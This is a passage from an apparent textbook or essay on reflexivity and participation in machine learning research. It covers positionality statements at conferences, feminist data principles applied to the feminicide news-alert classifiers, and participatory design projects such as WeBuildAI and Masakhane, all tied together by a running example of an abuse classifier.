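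ACM RESPECT's review form is harder to defend. Reviewers use it to judge whether a paper has a "high-quality positionality statement". They look for evidence of how the authors' identities influenced the work, and for a statement of how close the authors are to the subject, with disability as the example. Yet under the call for papers, authors must fully anonymise their submissions. A disabled author in a small field has to choose between a lower mark, a vague answer and a disclosure that may identify them. The conference could keep the question about influence on the work, which is a good one, and let authors answer by describing a decision they made, without naming an identity.

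In 2024, FAccT let authors put a positionality statement on the extra page of their submission. Its 2025 guide listed these statements among the sections to leave out until after review (ACM FAccT, 2025), and for 2027 they are optional. Leaving them out during review protects anonymity, but Glessmer (2024), in a blog post reviewing the debate, asks why anyone should include a statement later if reviewers could do without it. A statement added after review can still help readers decide how far to rely on the results, but it comes too late to improve the research.

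Glessmer also reports Oswald's objection that the journals and reviewers demanding disclosure rarely acknowledge their own power. I think the objection is fair, especially when a venue recommends a statement rather than requiring one. A senior author can ignore the recommendation, but a doctoral student who needs the publication may guess that reviewers expect a statement. A venue that recommends statements should at least tell reviewers not to penalise authors who leave them out.

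A decision record avoids much of this. Authors would list up to five choices that might have affected the conclusion. For each, they would give one reasonable alternative and either a test of it or the reason for not testing it. The abuse team would list the format of the posts, the threshold and the annotators' country. Reviewers who know the field could ask why the choice of metric was missing. Authors might still pick only choices that turned out not to matter.

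It also works better for papers that have nothing to do with people. When Pownall and Cordoba argued that statements are relevant to all research, a reader asked what one could say in a paper on the gaps between prime numbers. Pownall answered that a scholar whose career rests on one hypothesis may interact with the data differently from one who thinks the literature is wrong. Two commenters replied that such a paper has no data and that its proofs are either correct or not. One of them said a computer check would be the gold standard. The other added that mathematicians already state their assumptions and explain in the introduction why they chose the problem.

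The mathematicians have the stronger argument. An author's motives can explain why a theorem exists, but they don't affect whether it is true. The same applies to a machine learning paper that proves how fast a training method converges. If the authors then claim that the theorem explains how real models behave, they have chosen which models to test, and they could note that choice in one line of a decision record.

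The most sensible policy for a general machine learning conference is probably to ask for a short decision record with the submission, permit a positionality statement in the final version, and give no credit for the researchers' identities. Interview studies would also need an account of how the interviewer relates to the participants.

### How a venue could test its policy

Most of the evidence so far concerns what authors write and what researchers think about it. Poole and Todd-Diaz (2026), for instance, surveyed information and library scientists about why they endorse or object to statements. Opinions can't show whether a statement changes how people judge a paper, or whether asking for one changes how researchers do their research. Schroeder and colleagues call for studies of whether attempts to encourage reflexivity work.

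An experiment on reviewers could use the abuse paper, with its American annotators left in as a deliberate flaw. Each reviewer would get one of four versions at random: one with no statement, two with lists of identities that differ in a single trait, and one with a decision record. Reviewers would score the paper and write down its problems. Any difference in scores between the two versions with lists would measure prejudice, because the research is identical. The decision record would be worth having if reviewers who read it found the flaw more often than the others did. The record should include only the fact that the team wrote the labelling instructions from its own understanding of English, since naming the problem would make the test too easy.

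Testing the effect on authors takes more papers. Suppose that 20 per cent of authors normally report testing an alternative to one of their choices, and that a request for a decision record raises this to 30 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290 papers.

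That makes 580 in all, more than the 416 papers FAccT published in its first five years. The request also has to come while authors can still change the study. FAccT's 2027 rules would make this possible, because authors whose papers need changes will have time to revise them before a second review. The chairs could ask a random half of those authors for a decision record, and some would have time to run a small check like the one on the 300 British posts. It might take several years of submissions to reach 580.

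## Feminist approaches to building machine learning systems

The abuse team's pilot led it to show annotators whole conversations, so reflection changed the study itself as well as the paper. Feminist researchers have tried to use reflection to change entire systems, beginning with the choice of problem. Their best-known guide is *Data Feminism* (2020), by Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT and Lauren Klein of Emory University, which sets out seven principles for people who work with data. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) restates these principles for AI and considers adding two more, on the environment and consent. It also gives economic power a larger place than the book did, because Klein and D'Ignazio think corporations have since captured AI research almost completely.

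The right-hand column of the table turns each principle into a decision for the abuse team.

| Principle | What it asks of researchers | A decision in the abuse study |
|---|---|---|
| Examine power | Find out whom a system serves and whom it disadvantages | Choose whether the classifier serves the company's moderators or the people who receive abuse |
| Challenge power | Use data to work against injustice | Count the reports of abuse that the company ignored |
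| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Question categories that divide and rank people | Add a third label for insults that a writer quotes or has reclaimed |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Treat feelings and lived experience as sources of knowledge | Let annotators mark posts that frighten them, and check whether the definition of abuse covers these |
| Embrace pluralism | Combine perspectives, giving priority to the people most affected | Write the labelling instructions with people who have been targets |
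| Consider context | Learn how the data came about | Find out which posts the company removed before the team collected its sample |
| Make labour visible | Credit and value everyone's work | Report annotators' pay, and name those who want to be named |
| Environment (possible addition) | Count the energy and water that a system uses | Use the smallest classifier that does the job |
| Consent (possible addition) | Ask people before using what they made | Ask writers before publishing their posts in a dataset |

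These principles are arguably too general to settle a technical choice. "Consider context" is a reason to show annotators the conversation, but the team must still decide whether to show two preceding posts or ten. The principles can also conflict. Embracing pluralism is a reason to recruit targets of abuse and record who they are, but Klein and D'Ignazio warn of a "paradox of exposure", in which the people who would gain most from being counted are also those most endangered by it. If the team's list of targets leaked, it would help the people who threaten them.

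*Situated Data, Situated Systems* turns the principles into more specific activities for language-processing researchers to do before, during and after they write a data statement, the document that describes a dataset. These activities help researchers remember the principles at the right moment, but researchers still can't use them to choose between two posts and ten. The principles are better defended as a way to suggest options a team would otherwise overlook, which the team then has to decide between through experiments or negotiation. Testing whether they do this requires looking at projects that used them.

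### Counting feminicides from the news

The fullest example is Data Against Feminicide, a project that D'Ignazio runs with activists and other researchers. Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Many Latin American activists prefer this term to "femicide" because it includes the state's part in letting the killings continue. Official records are often incomplete, so activists compile their own, mostly from news reports. Researchers call these records counterdata. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes a database that an activist and geophysicist in Mexico built from daily crime coverage. The database showed that official figures were too low.

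For *Feminicide and counterdata production*, D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten activist groups in the Americas, for between 77 and 115 minutes each, to find out where they needed help. The researchers found that the activists organised their data work around care, memory and justice. The activists were short of time and money, and reading about violent deaths every day affected their mental health. They had therefore set the basic problem before the machine learning began.

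Two of the groups helped to design a pair of tools. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places, ages and dates in an article. The other sends email alerts, and Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, explain how it works:

1. Each day, the system searches several news services using keywords and sources chosen for each group. One service, Media Cloud, collects stories from more than 60,000 outlets.
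2. It extracts the text and publication date of each story.
3. A classifier scores the text, and the system keeps stories that score above 0.75 unless someone changes the setting.
4. The system finds people's names, ages and dates in the remaining stories, and uses them to group stories about the same killing.
5. It emails the group a list of links.

The activists influenced several of these steps. The system groups stories because activists said reading many accounts of one death was frustrating and exhausting. It searches local outlets they had been checking by hand, and looks for names and ages because activists check for those when reviewing an article.

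The activists' most important decision was to reject full automation. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, they did so because no definition of feminicide could cover every context and because they saw recording each case as a way to honour the woman and keep her from being forgotten. They wanted to spend less time searching but still read about each woman themselves, whereas an engineer who saw reading as a burden would have tried to remove as much of it as possible.

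### Training the classifier and testing it

In *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, Dogan (2022) describes how news articles were collected and labelled. An activist group supplied a search query, and the lab and a partner group sorted articles into those that reported a feminicide and those that did not. Other activists sent more examples of both kinds. The team trained the English and Spanish models on about 400 labelled articles each, few by the field's standards but enough for a simple model. The team eventually used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the text and converts the total into a probability.

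The model correctly classified 81 per cent of the 74 articles that the team had set aside, making 14 errors. It identified 93 per cent of the feminicide articles (its recall), so it missed at most five, since 7 per cent of 74 is about five. At least nine of the errors were therefore false alarms. Together, the accuracy and recall imply that the model wrongly flagged at least 19 per cent of the irrelevant articles.

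These figures poorly predicted the system's results in daily use. The system searches about 15,000 stories a day for Women Count USA, a group that records killings of women and girls in the United States, and passes on 0.94 per cent of them, or about 140. If it wrongly flagged 19 per cent, the group would get well over 2,000 irrelevant stories a day. The daily stories are probably easier to reject than the articles in the test set, and the threshold of 0.75 may be stricter than the one used in the test. Mumalá, a group in Argentina, gets 9 per cent of the stories from a much smaller search, or about 70 a day.

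If the scores worked as probabilities, 0.75 would be the right threshold for someone who considers showing an irrelevant story three times as harmful as missing a relevant one. This weighting can make sense even for a human rights project, because every irrelevant story takes time and may describe another violent death. If several newspapers report a killing, the group can miss one story and still find the case.

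Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. They filled in weekly surveys, met for a focus group halfway through and discussed the results with the researchers at the end. In one survey question, they rated how much they agreed that the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing that week, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| What the group tracked | Average answer |
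|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in incidents involving police officers | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in a region or country (four groups) | 3.86 |

The groups that tracked all feminicides found several cases a week with the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. One activist at Women Count USA reported finding 38 cases in one week, from sources she had never seen. The other three groups sometimes got no relevant articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the alerts wasted their time.

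### Victims whom the news leaves out

Dogan suggests the failure may have occurred because the training data included too few articles about Black and Indigenous women, whose deaths journalists often describe differently, or because the search query was too general to find such articles. Bhargava and colleagues add that news reports often omit a victim's race and misgender trans victims, so the words a classifier would need are missing or wrong.

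Even a classifier that treated every article alike would be more likely to miss killings that few newspapers report. Suppose it passes on each relevant article with a probability of 60 per cent, independently of the others. If five newspapers report a killing, the group will hear of it with a probability of 99 per cent (1 − 0.4⁵). If only one does, the probability is 60 per cent. Articles about the same killing often share their wording, so the classifier's errors won't be fully independent and the real gap will be smaller. But women whom the press neglects are still more likely to be missing from the activists' records, and the classifier can't find deaths that no newspaper reports.

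The researchers responded by collecting new data and building separate models for these groups. For killings by police, they trained one model on all the articles to recognise police violence. They trained a second only on articles about police violence, to make the harder distinction between feminicides and other cases. In early evaluations, the new models returned a much higher share of relevant articles than the general one, though Bhargava and colleagues don't give the figures. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, the project's main paper on the classifiers, describes repeated rounds of labelling aimed at the models' weaknesses, in which the team also questioned who counts as a victim of feminicide.

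The team's members justify the new models by different principles, which is relevant to the statistician's objection. Dogan cites rethinking binaries and hierarchies, while Bhargava and colleagues cite considering context and embracing pluralism. If different principles can support the same decision equally well, they probably didn't determine it. The team learned from the low ratings that something was wrong, and took the two-model design from ordinary machine learning. The principles gave the team a reason to keep working on a problem that affected only some of its users.

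New models couldn't fix every problem. Some Black and Indigenous news outlets publish mainly on Facebook, by text message or as PDFs, or don't publish online at all, so the system can't collect their stories. A Media Cloud outage in late 2021 and early 2022 also left the alerts without content for more than three months, and many groups stopped using them. The research team owns the servers, so activists depend on a university project to keep the alerts running. Dogan concludes that "participatory methods cannot fully mitigate these failures".

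### From finding cases to criticising the coverage

Twenty-six groups had set up almost 100 searches by 2022, and the system was processing about 100,000 stories a day. It was still in use in December 2024, when it supplied articles for a new phase of the project. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes this phase, in which activists, journalists and researchers label good and bad practices in news reports about feminicide. Bad practices include blaming the victim and quoting a neighbour who calls the killer a good father. The labels might eventually help train a tool for editors, or one that activists could use to hold newspapers to account.

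Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part between December 2024 and October 2025. The researchers drafted a list of practices from published guidelines and asked participants to correct it. Participants had the team include photographs as well as text. They also added the use of passive sentences to excuse the killer, which is common in Spanish-language coverage. In one session, participants found six problems in an article that the researchers had already labelled as a demonstration.

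They couldn't agree on a single list for everyone. Some thought reports should give the exact location of a killing and others disagreed, because countries document crimes differently. Translation also caused trouble. The team's English example of sensational language, "passionate outburst", became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase people have long used to excuse such killings.

The researchers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, and they agreed on a working list. Gao and colleagues call this a "tactical consensus", meaning a practical agreement for one purpose and one context. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya and found agreement much harder to reach. Embracing pluralism was in tension with considering context here, and the team found a workable balance only by trying both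 arrangements.

The principles also didn't settle how much to pay participants. Participants received $60 for a preparatory meeting and workshop, or $100 if they also led a discussion. For later labelling at home, everyone received $40, and those who labelled at least five articles got an extra $50 to $150. The researchers wanted to avoid rewarding only productivity, but one person could receive $40 for labelling a single article, while someone who labelled 60 earned at most $190, or about $3 per article. The researchers set these amounts themselves, partly because they thought participants could have little influence on the budget.

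Gao and colleagues also describe the research team in their method section and explain that they used English, Spanish and Portuguese in the first workshop because these were already the project's working languages.

So far the new phase has produced a dataset but no tool, and some participants doubt that it needs one. They worried that AI would make stories more alike or introduce false information. One hoped the discussions would teach people enough about news coverage to make an AI system unnecessary. The researchers take this possibility seriously, which is unusual in a project that began by asking what AI could do. Participants' feedback was very positive, but most already shared feminist commitments and had chosen to take part, so it can't show how well the workshops would suit a more divided group.

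### Four concepts as design exercises

In 2021, Goda Klumbytė, Claude Draude and Alex Taylor ran a series of workshops on using feminist theory to design machine learning systems. Participants spent a day on each of four concepts, hearing an introduction and then doing exercises in which they developed an imaginary system. *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design* (Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude, 2023) summarises the exercises and their results.

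**Situating** comes from Haraway's idea of situated knowledge. Participants examined the standpoint behind their own habits and those of their discipline, and asked which communities they felt accountable to. The abuse team might feel accountable to the people who receive threats, and could then ask why it reports its progress only to the company.

**Figuring** means identifying or inventing a figure that represents ideas about a technology, as Haraway did with the cyborg. Participants used such figures to reveal the cultural assumptions and power relations in a system. The abuse team might notice that it always pictures an abuser as an anonymous stranger, which would give it reason to check whether the classifier recognises threats from a former partner, who may frighten someone without using insults.

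**Diffracting** means reading one body of thought through another, and is named after the pattern two waves make when they meet. Participants examined their imaginary system in relation to the institutions, disciplines and cultural norms around it. The abuse team could read its labelling instructions alongside harassment law, which often depends on a course of conduct. A person who sends someone 40 mildly unpleasant messages may be harassing them, but a classifier that scores each message separately could pass all 40.

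**Critical fabulation** comes from the historian Saidiya Hartman, who uses informed storytelling to work with archives of Atlantic slavery that leave out the voices of enslaved people. Participants used the method to write stories about their system from different perspectives. By writing about a user whose account the company suspends overnight, the abuse team might realize that it had never asked how an appeal works. An invented story can suggest a problem, but the team would still have to look for evidence.

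Klumbytė and colleagues report that participants moved from discussing fairness towards discussing justice, and thought more about their own accountability and about marginalised perspectives. This is roughly what one would expect, since the organisers had invited them to align with feminist and other approaches critical of power. The workshops used speculative systems, so they couldn't show whether the exercises lead to a better classifier or fewer harmful errors. A team could test this by randomly assigning half its members to do an exercise and the other half to discuss the design freely for the same amount of time, then counting the testable problems each half found.

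### A detector for Egyptian Arabic

A more recent project is much closer to the abuse study. KVINFO's *Preventing Hate Online* (2026) describes a tool for detecting gendered hate speech in Egyptian Arabic. KVINFO, a Danish gender equality organisation, began developing it in 2025 with International Media Support, the Jordan Open Source Association and Tadwein. They drew on an earlier pilot in Jordan, held focus groups with experts, had people annotate the data and trained people to teach others how to use the tool.

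The partners built the tool for activists, researchers and journalists, including people with little technical knowledge. The abuse team's classifier would identify posts for a company to remove, whereas this tool can help people outside the company document what women face online. The intended use affects which errors matter. A journalist looking for examples can tolerate missed posts, but a researcher estimating the prevalence of hate speech can't.

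KVINFO aims for "high precision of detection". In its technical sense, precision is the share of flagged posts that are hate speech, so it doesn't measure how many hateful posts a tool misses. A tool that flags 50 posts, 48 of them correctly, has a precision of 96 per cent, but if the data contain 1,000 hateful posts, it has missed 952. Users therefore also need to know the tool's recall, which is the share of hateful posts it flags, preferably for each kind of target.

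Others have started to apply the principles to language models. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) proposes a way to check how well language models match the values of people who practise restorative and transformative justice, which respond to harm by repairing it and changing its causes instead of relying on punishment. The paper uses participatory research, in which the people concerned help carry out the study.

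### Feminist practice or just careful practice

Much of this work looks like ordinary good engineering. Textbooks already tell developers to talk to users, get experts to label the data and examine errors by group. On this view, any careful team would have built the same alerts, and calling the work "feminist" only adds a political label that may put some people off.

One reply is that teams learn what counts as careful from their field. In the data science course that Raman and colleagues took, an assignment stated that keeping patients with unusual records would make the model worse. The final project let students use any method and ranked them on a leaderboard by their models' performance on hidden data. A careful student would have learned to remove those patients to improve the score. Someone can therefore follow the rules carefully without asking whom the model fails.

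The pilot of the alerts supports a second reply. Weighted equally, the seven groups' ratings averaged about 3.4, slightly above the neutral 3. A team could have reported this as a modest success and kept the general model. The researchers could see the failure because three of the seven groups tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women. They treated it as a reason to build new models. A careful team without feminist commitments could have done the same, but good technique alone doesn't determine which users to include in a pilot or how much work a small group of them deserves.

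The cases don't show that feminist teams build better systems, because nobody has compared them with similar teams that worked differently. Klein and D'Ignazio contrast the alerts with the many unused AI tools that developers built without consultation, but don't test whether the consultation made the difference. The effect of feminist theory is also hard to separate from that of involving activists. The researchers' principles made them want to share decisions, but it was the activists who rejected full automation.

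A team can use many of these practices without accepting all the politics behind them. Klein and D'Ignazio argue that capitalism depends on preserving unequal power. A developer who disagrees can still pay annotators properly and build a separate model for people the general model serves badly. But that developer would need another reason to spend months on a model for three small groups when the general one already satisfies most users.

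## Participatory approaches and who gets to decide

The activists who advised on the feminicide alerts rejected full automation, and the researchers designed the system around that decision. Few people get to make such a large decision about an AI system that affects them. Participatory design, in which the people affected by a system take part in decisions about it, began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to give workers a say in how their jobs and workplaces would change. AI researchers now use the word "participatory" both for projects that a community runs itself and for projects with much less involvement. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," said one researcher interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023).

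### From being consulted to owning the project

Delgado and colleagues compared nine traditions of participation, from participatory design to the mathematical theory of voting, and derived four modes from them. The right-hand column applies these modes to the abuse study.

| Mode | What participants do | In the abuse study |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences, which the project's leaders interpret | People who have lost posts say which errors they mind most |
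| Include | Discuss options that the leaders have set | They debate thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with moderators |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | They propose a lower threshold for threats than for insults |
| Own | Decide how the project runs as well as what it produces | They set the research question and choose the researchers |

A team can consult people about one decision and collaborate with them on another. Delgado and colleagues therefore ask why people take part in a project, which decisions are open to discussion, who is involved, and what form the participation takes. They don't assume that every project should aim for ownership.

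They then read 80 papers whose authors had used participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the authors.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, including its features, objective or threshold | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
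| Rule out using AI | 0 |

In 74 of the projects, the leaders also chose the participants. The last row shows zero partly because Delgado and colleagues included only papers about designing an AI system. A project that stopped because participants didn't want the system would not have qualified.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is more encouraging. In its collection of 131 participatory AI projects, people helped define the problem in 85 and took part in governance in 72. But Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and looked mainly for public, civic and humanitarian ones. The searches were also mostly in English and German, so neither collection can show what is typical worldwide. Both collections show little participation in building the model itself. Mushkani recorded participation in model development in nine projects and in training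 in 16. The threshold and the choice of metric in the abuse study are decisions of this kind, so the team would find few examples to copy.

### Building an algorithm to share out food

The best-documented example of people influencing a model comes from 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, its dispatchers choose a recipient such as a food pantry, and volunteers drive the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipients got 70 per cent of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would reduce the work and spread the food more fairly. Somebody had to decide how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

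Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year working on this with 23 participants: staff, volunteers, donors and people from recipient organisations. The process had five steps:

1. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. Eight factors described each recipient, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since its last donation. From the answers, a program learned how much weight the participant gave each factor.
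2. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rules.
3. They compared the learned model with their own rules on 50 new pairs and picked the one that represented them better. Of the 15 who got this far, ten picked the learned model.
4. For each real donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points.
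5. A dispatcher sees the 12 highest-scoring recipients, with an explanation, and makes the final choice.

One participant, who ran a shelter and food pantry, kept his own rules even though they predicted only 76 per cent of his later choices and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought a policy should follow from principles and didn't trust the choices he had made case by case. An engineer who picked the more accurate model would have overruled him. Another participant realised while writing her rules that she had been inconsistent about the size of organisations, and decided size should not count.

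Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and all but one wanted unequal weights. *WeBuildAI* reports average weights of 46 per cent for staff, 24 for recipient organisations, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 per cent of the vote, more than all the donors together. Even the donors mostly agreed that donors should count least, because they have nothing more to do with the food once it leaves their premises.

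When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. Participants also considered the result fair. A test on past donations can't show which recommendations dispatchers would follow, but it is stronger evidence than most participatory projects offer because it compares outcomes.

The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually don't know where the food comes from and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white. Delgado and colleagues found such stand-ins in many projects and warn that they may misjudge what the absent people want. They also worry that models that vote on people's behalf keep using old preferences after those people have changed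 their minds. One interviewee, who had built such a system, compared it to "trying to hit a moving target".

The participants in Pittsburgh had real influence over how the algorithm weighed need against distance, which is rare. But the nonprofit had already decided to use an algorithm, and the researchers had chosen the eight factors from earlier interviews.

### Communities that run their own projects

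Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is a community of researchers and speakers of African languages who build language technology themselves. In 2020 Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues described its work on machine translation in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*. Participants, some without formal training in the field, produced datasets and translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and people judged translation quality for about a third of those languages. No outside client had to approve the choice of languages. A speaker who noticed a bad translation could help correct the data or the model, whereas a consulted user could only report it.

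Masakhane released its data and models openly, which helps other speakers build on them but makes it hard to refuse anyone else who wants to use them. According to Mushkani, some Indigenous language projects keep the power to refuse by giving the community authority over licences. A community that owns its data has to decide whether it values open access or control over use more.

Queer in AI, an organisation of queer people in the field, has mostly changed institutions rather than models. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, report that it has helped conferences including NeurIPS, ICML and ACL to revise their registration forms and diversity surveys, protect queer participants' privacy and set up procedures for authors who change their names. These procedures also benefit authors who have never attended a meeting. Dudy and colleagues regard Queer in AI as an exception,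 because few groups have used participatory design to change how major AI conferences run. The organisation has itself identified the need for English and an internet connection as a barrier to taking part.

University researchers can also join a community's existing campaign. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) reviews 26 papers on participatory AI, design and justice, selected from 202 HCI publications screened from the period 2019 to July 2025. Eighteen focused on defining the problem, four on systems already in use, and four on the whole life of a system. Ten of the 26 offered theory or methods without reporting a project with participants.

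The researchers worked as equal partners with a community in only four of the 26. One of the four concerned "smart" streetlights in San Diego, where a researcher sat on the steering committee of a coalition trying to influence the city's plans. Lupetti and colleagues recommend such alliances partly because they can continue after a research grant ends. Their search required the word "justice" in the abstract, so it would have missed projects like WeBuildAI whose authors wrote about fairness or governance.

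### When participants write the criteria

Two studies from 2026 gave participants unusual freedom over content but little power over what happened next.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to judge a model that rates people's credit. Participants first explained what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them eight standard metrics and a prototype that let them turn their own ideas into tests and run them on the model immediately. Each session took about 95 minutes.

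The 18 participants created 47 criteria. Fifteen applied a standard metric, eight combined several, and six used a new formula for comparing outcomes. The other 18 set rules for how the model could use information, such as leaving out gender or giving credit history the most weight. Experts usually check whether a model disadvantages people by age or gender, but only two of the 15 criteria based on a standard metric did so. One participant wanted to protect unskilled workers:

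P(rated good | good credit, unskilled) = P(rated good | good credit, other job).

An expert who checked only legally protected characteristics would not have run this test. But some of the participants' rules might not achieve what they wanted, since a model without access to gender can still pick up differences between men and women from other information. The standard metrics may also have influenced participants. Feedback from a pilot suggested that they didn't, but every participant in the study saw them. A bank could not satisfy all 47 criteria at once, especially as some fairness criteria are mathematically incompatible. Someone would have to choose among them, and no bank had agreed to use any.

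Dudy and colleagues tried something similar with the FAccT conference. At the 2025 meeting, six people wrote 33 statements that began with phrases such as "FAccT is" or "FAccT should not". The organisers put these on Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but can't reply to each other. By 1 August, 128 people had cast about 4,500 votes. After the organisers removed two unintelligible statements, 59 remained.

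| Proposal | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run local meetups for people who can't get visas | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Set prices by countries' income | 68% | 14% | 19% |
| Hold poster sessions | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| Stop paying attendees' costs, to need less sponsorship | 3% | 72% | 25% |

Voters disagreed much more about corporate money. The anonymous vote suggests that the community was divided, though it might have seemed united at the conference's town hall, where a speaker who criticised corporate money had received a standing ovation. Some people will not speak against a cheering audience, which is a good reason to ask for views in more than one way.

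The voters may not represent the community. Their number equals about 6.5 per cent of the membership of its main Slack channel, and because they voted anonymously, the organisers couldn't check how typical they were. Only nine people came back to vote on newer statements, so late proposals, including the local meetups, the most popular idea in the table, had fewer votes. The organisers wrote a report and shared a draft with the conference's leaders, but participants didn't help to revise it, and nobody had promised to act on it. By contrast, when people in Taiwan used the online platform vTaiwan to discuss Uber's arrival in 2015, the government wrote regulations that drew on the points they had agreed on.

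### How participation fails

Mona Sloane and colleagues helped to popularise the term "participation-washing" for projects that claim credit for participation but give participants no real influence. Lupetti and colleagues summarise their argument as distinguishing three kinds of participation: work, consultation and justice. Participation as justice means a long partnership that tries to correct structural harm. Participation as work is by far the most common, because anyone who labels data, or whose posts end up in a dataset, contributes to an AI system. Much of this work is hidden and badly paid or unpaid. Readers have reason to be suspicious of a paper that counts annotators as participants but mentions no decision that they could change. Workers can also organise themselves. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes Turkopticon, a tool that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk use to assess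 the people who hire them and to support one another.

Readers can spot unrepresentative participants by comparing the people who took part with the people the system will act on. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that the team had started with "the people we could easily contact" and left out those it most wanted to help. Another used colleagues at a technology company to represent whole demographic groups. Such participants may have useful ideas, but the paper should not present those ideas as the community's view.

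If a paper doesn't report participants rejecting a proposal, delaying anything or changing the plan, they may have agreed with everything, but it is more likely that they had no power over the important decisions. Several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said their organisations let people discuss how to introduce an AI system but not whether to introduce one.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) gives an example of how consultation can make a process look more inclusive than it is. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a score to help screen calls about possible child abuse or neglect. The county presented the process behind it as a model of responsible governance, with meetings for "key external stakeholders". The stakeholders it named included its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not the families whom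 the tool scores. Concerns that researchers had heard from affected families don't appear in the official documents, even as suggestions that the county considered and rejected. Officials may have had unrecorded conversations, but a family that wants to challenge the tool can't point to any answer the county gave.

Some researchers defend limited participation as better than none, but Delgado and colleagues argue that token participation can strengthen existing inequalities or take the place of something better. Both sides have a point, and much depends on what the organisers later claim the participation showed. An interview does little harm if the team reports it as an interview, but presenting it as the community's approval can make later objections look unreasonable. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results can cause "participation fatigue", which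 makes it harder for the next team to recruit anyone.

### Models with a billion users

All of these projects had a limited purpose and an identifiable group of people. A general-purpose language model has neither, and researchers disagree about whether participation can work for it.

A large number of users need not be much of an obstacle, at least to consultation. A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate the share who agree with a statement to within about three percentage points, whether the model has a million users or a billion. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) put this into practice by having about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then training a language model on the result. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

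Samples are much more likely to miss small groups than large ones. If one user in 1,000 speaks a certain language, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that a sample of 1,000 contains nobody who does. Even if one speaker is included, the other 999 will outvote them. Organisers can deliberately recruit more people from small groups, but then they have to decide which groups matter, and a model with many uses affects more groups than anyone could list.

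Critics also doubt that such votes reach the important decisions. Lupetti and colleagues cite Suresh and colleagues, who call the barrier to meaningful public influence a "participatory ceiling". Participation depends on local knowledge, but companies want one model that works everywhere. A few large companies own the infrastructure and set a pace that leaves little time to build relationships with communities. People who vote on a chatbot's rules usually have no say in what text it learns from or whether the company should build it.

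One response is to build a single system from components that different contributors supply, as in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026). The contributed models could vote on decisions using the Borda rule, as models do in WeBuildAI, and contributors could claim some share of control. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested this part, since they assembled and ran the systems themselves.

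Deeper participation seems more realistic for a particular use of a general model, such as a hospital's system for answering patients. The hospital can find its patients and nurses, pay them for their time and let them reject a design. This resembles the mix of local autonomy and common guidelines that *The Right to AI* suggests for large-scale participation. The patients still couldn't change how the model's developer trained it, so the hospital would be wrong to say they had helped govern the model. They could influence the developer only if the hospital was willing to stop buying from it.

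### Choosing a degree of participation and reporting it

A team can choose how far to involve people by working through these steps before it recruits anyone:

1. List the decisions and who has the power to make each one, using the contract and the earlier questions about power.
2. Name the people each decision affects most, and find out whether the team can reach them directly.
3. Choose a mode for each decision. Go further where people's values differ or where participants know things that the team doesn't, but never promise a power that the team doesn't have.
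4. Agree in writing how participants' views will become a decision, what happens if they disagree, and what they can refuse.
5. Pay them, and tell them what happened to each proposal.

Suppose the abuse team had done this at the start. It might have reached these answers:

| Decision | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of abuse | Collaborate | Targets and moderators may know insults that the team would miss |
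| Recommended threshold | Include, with a binding vote | The error counts are known, and people differ over which errors are worse |
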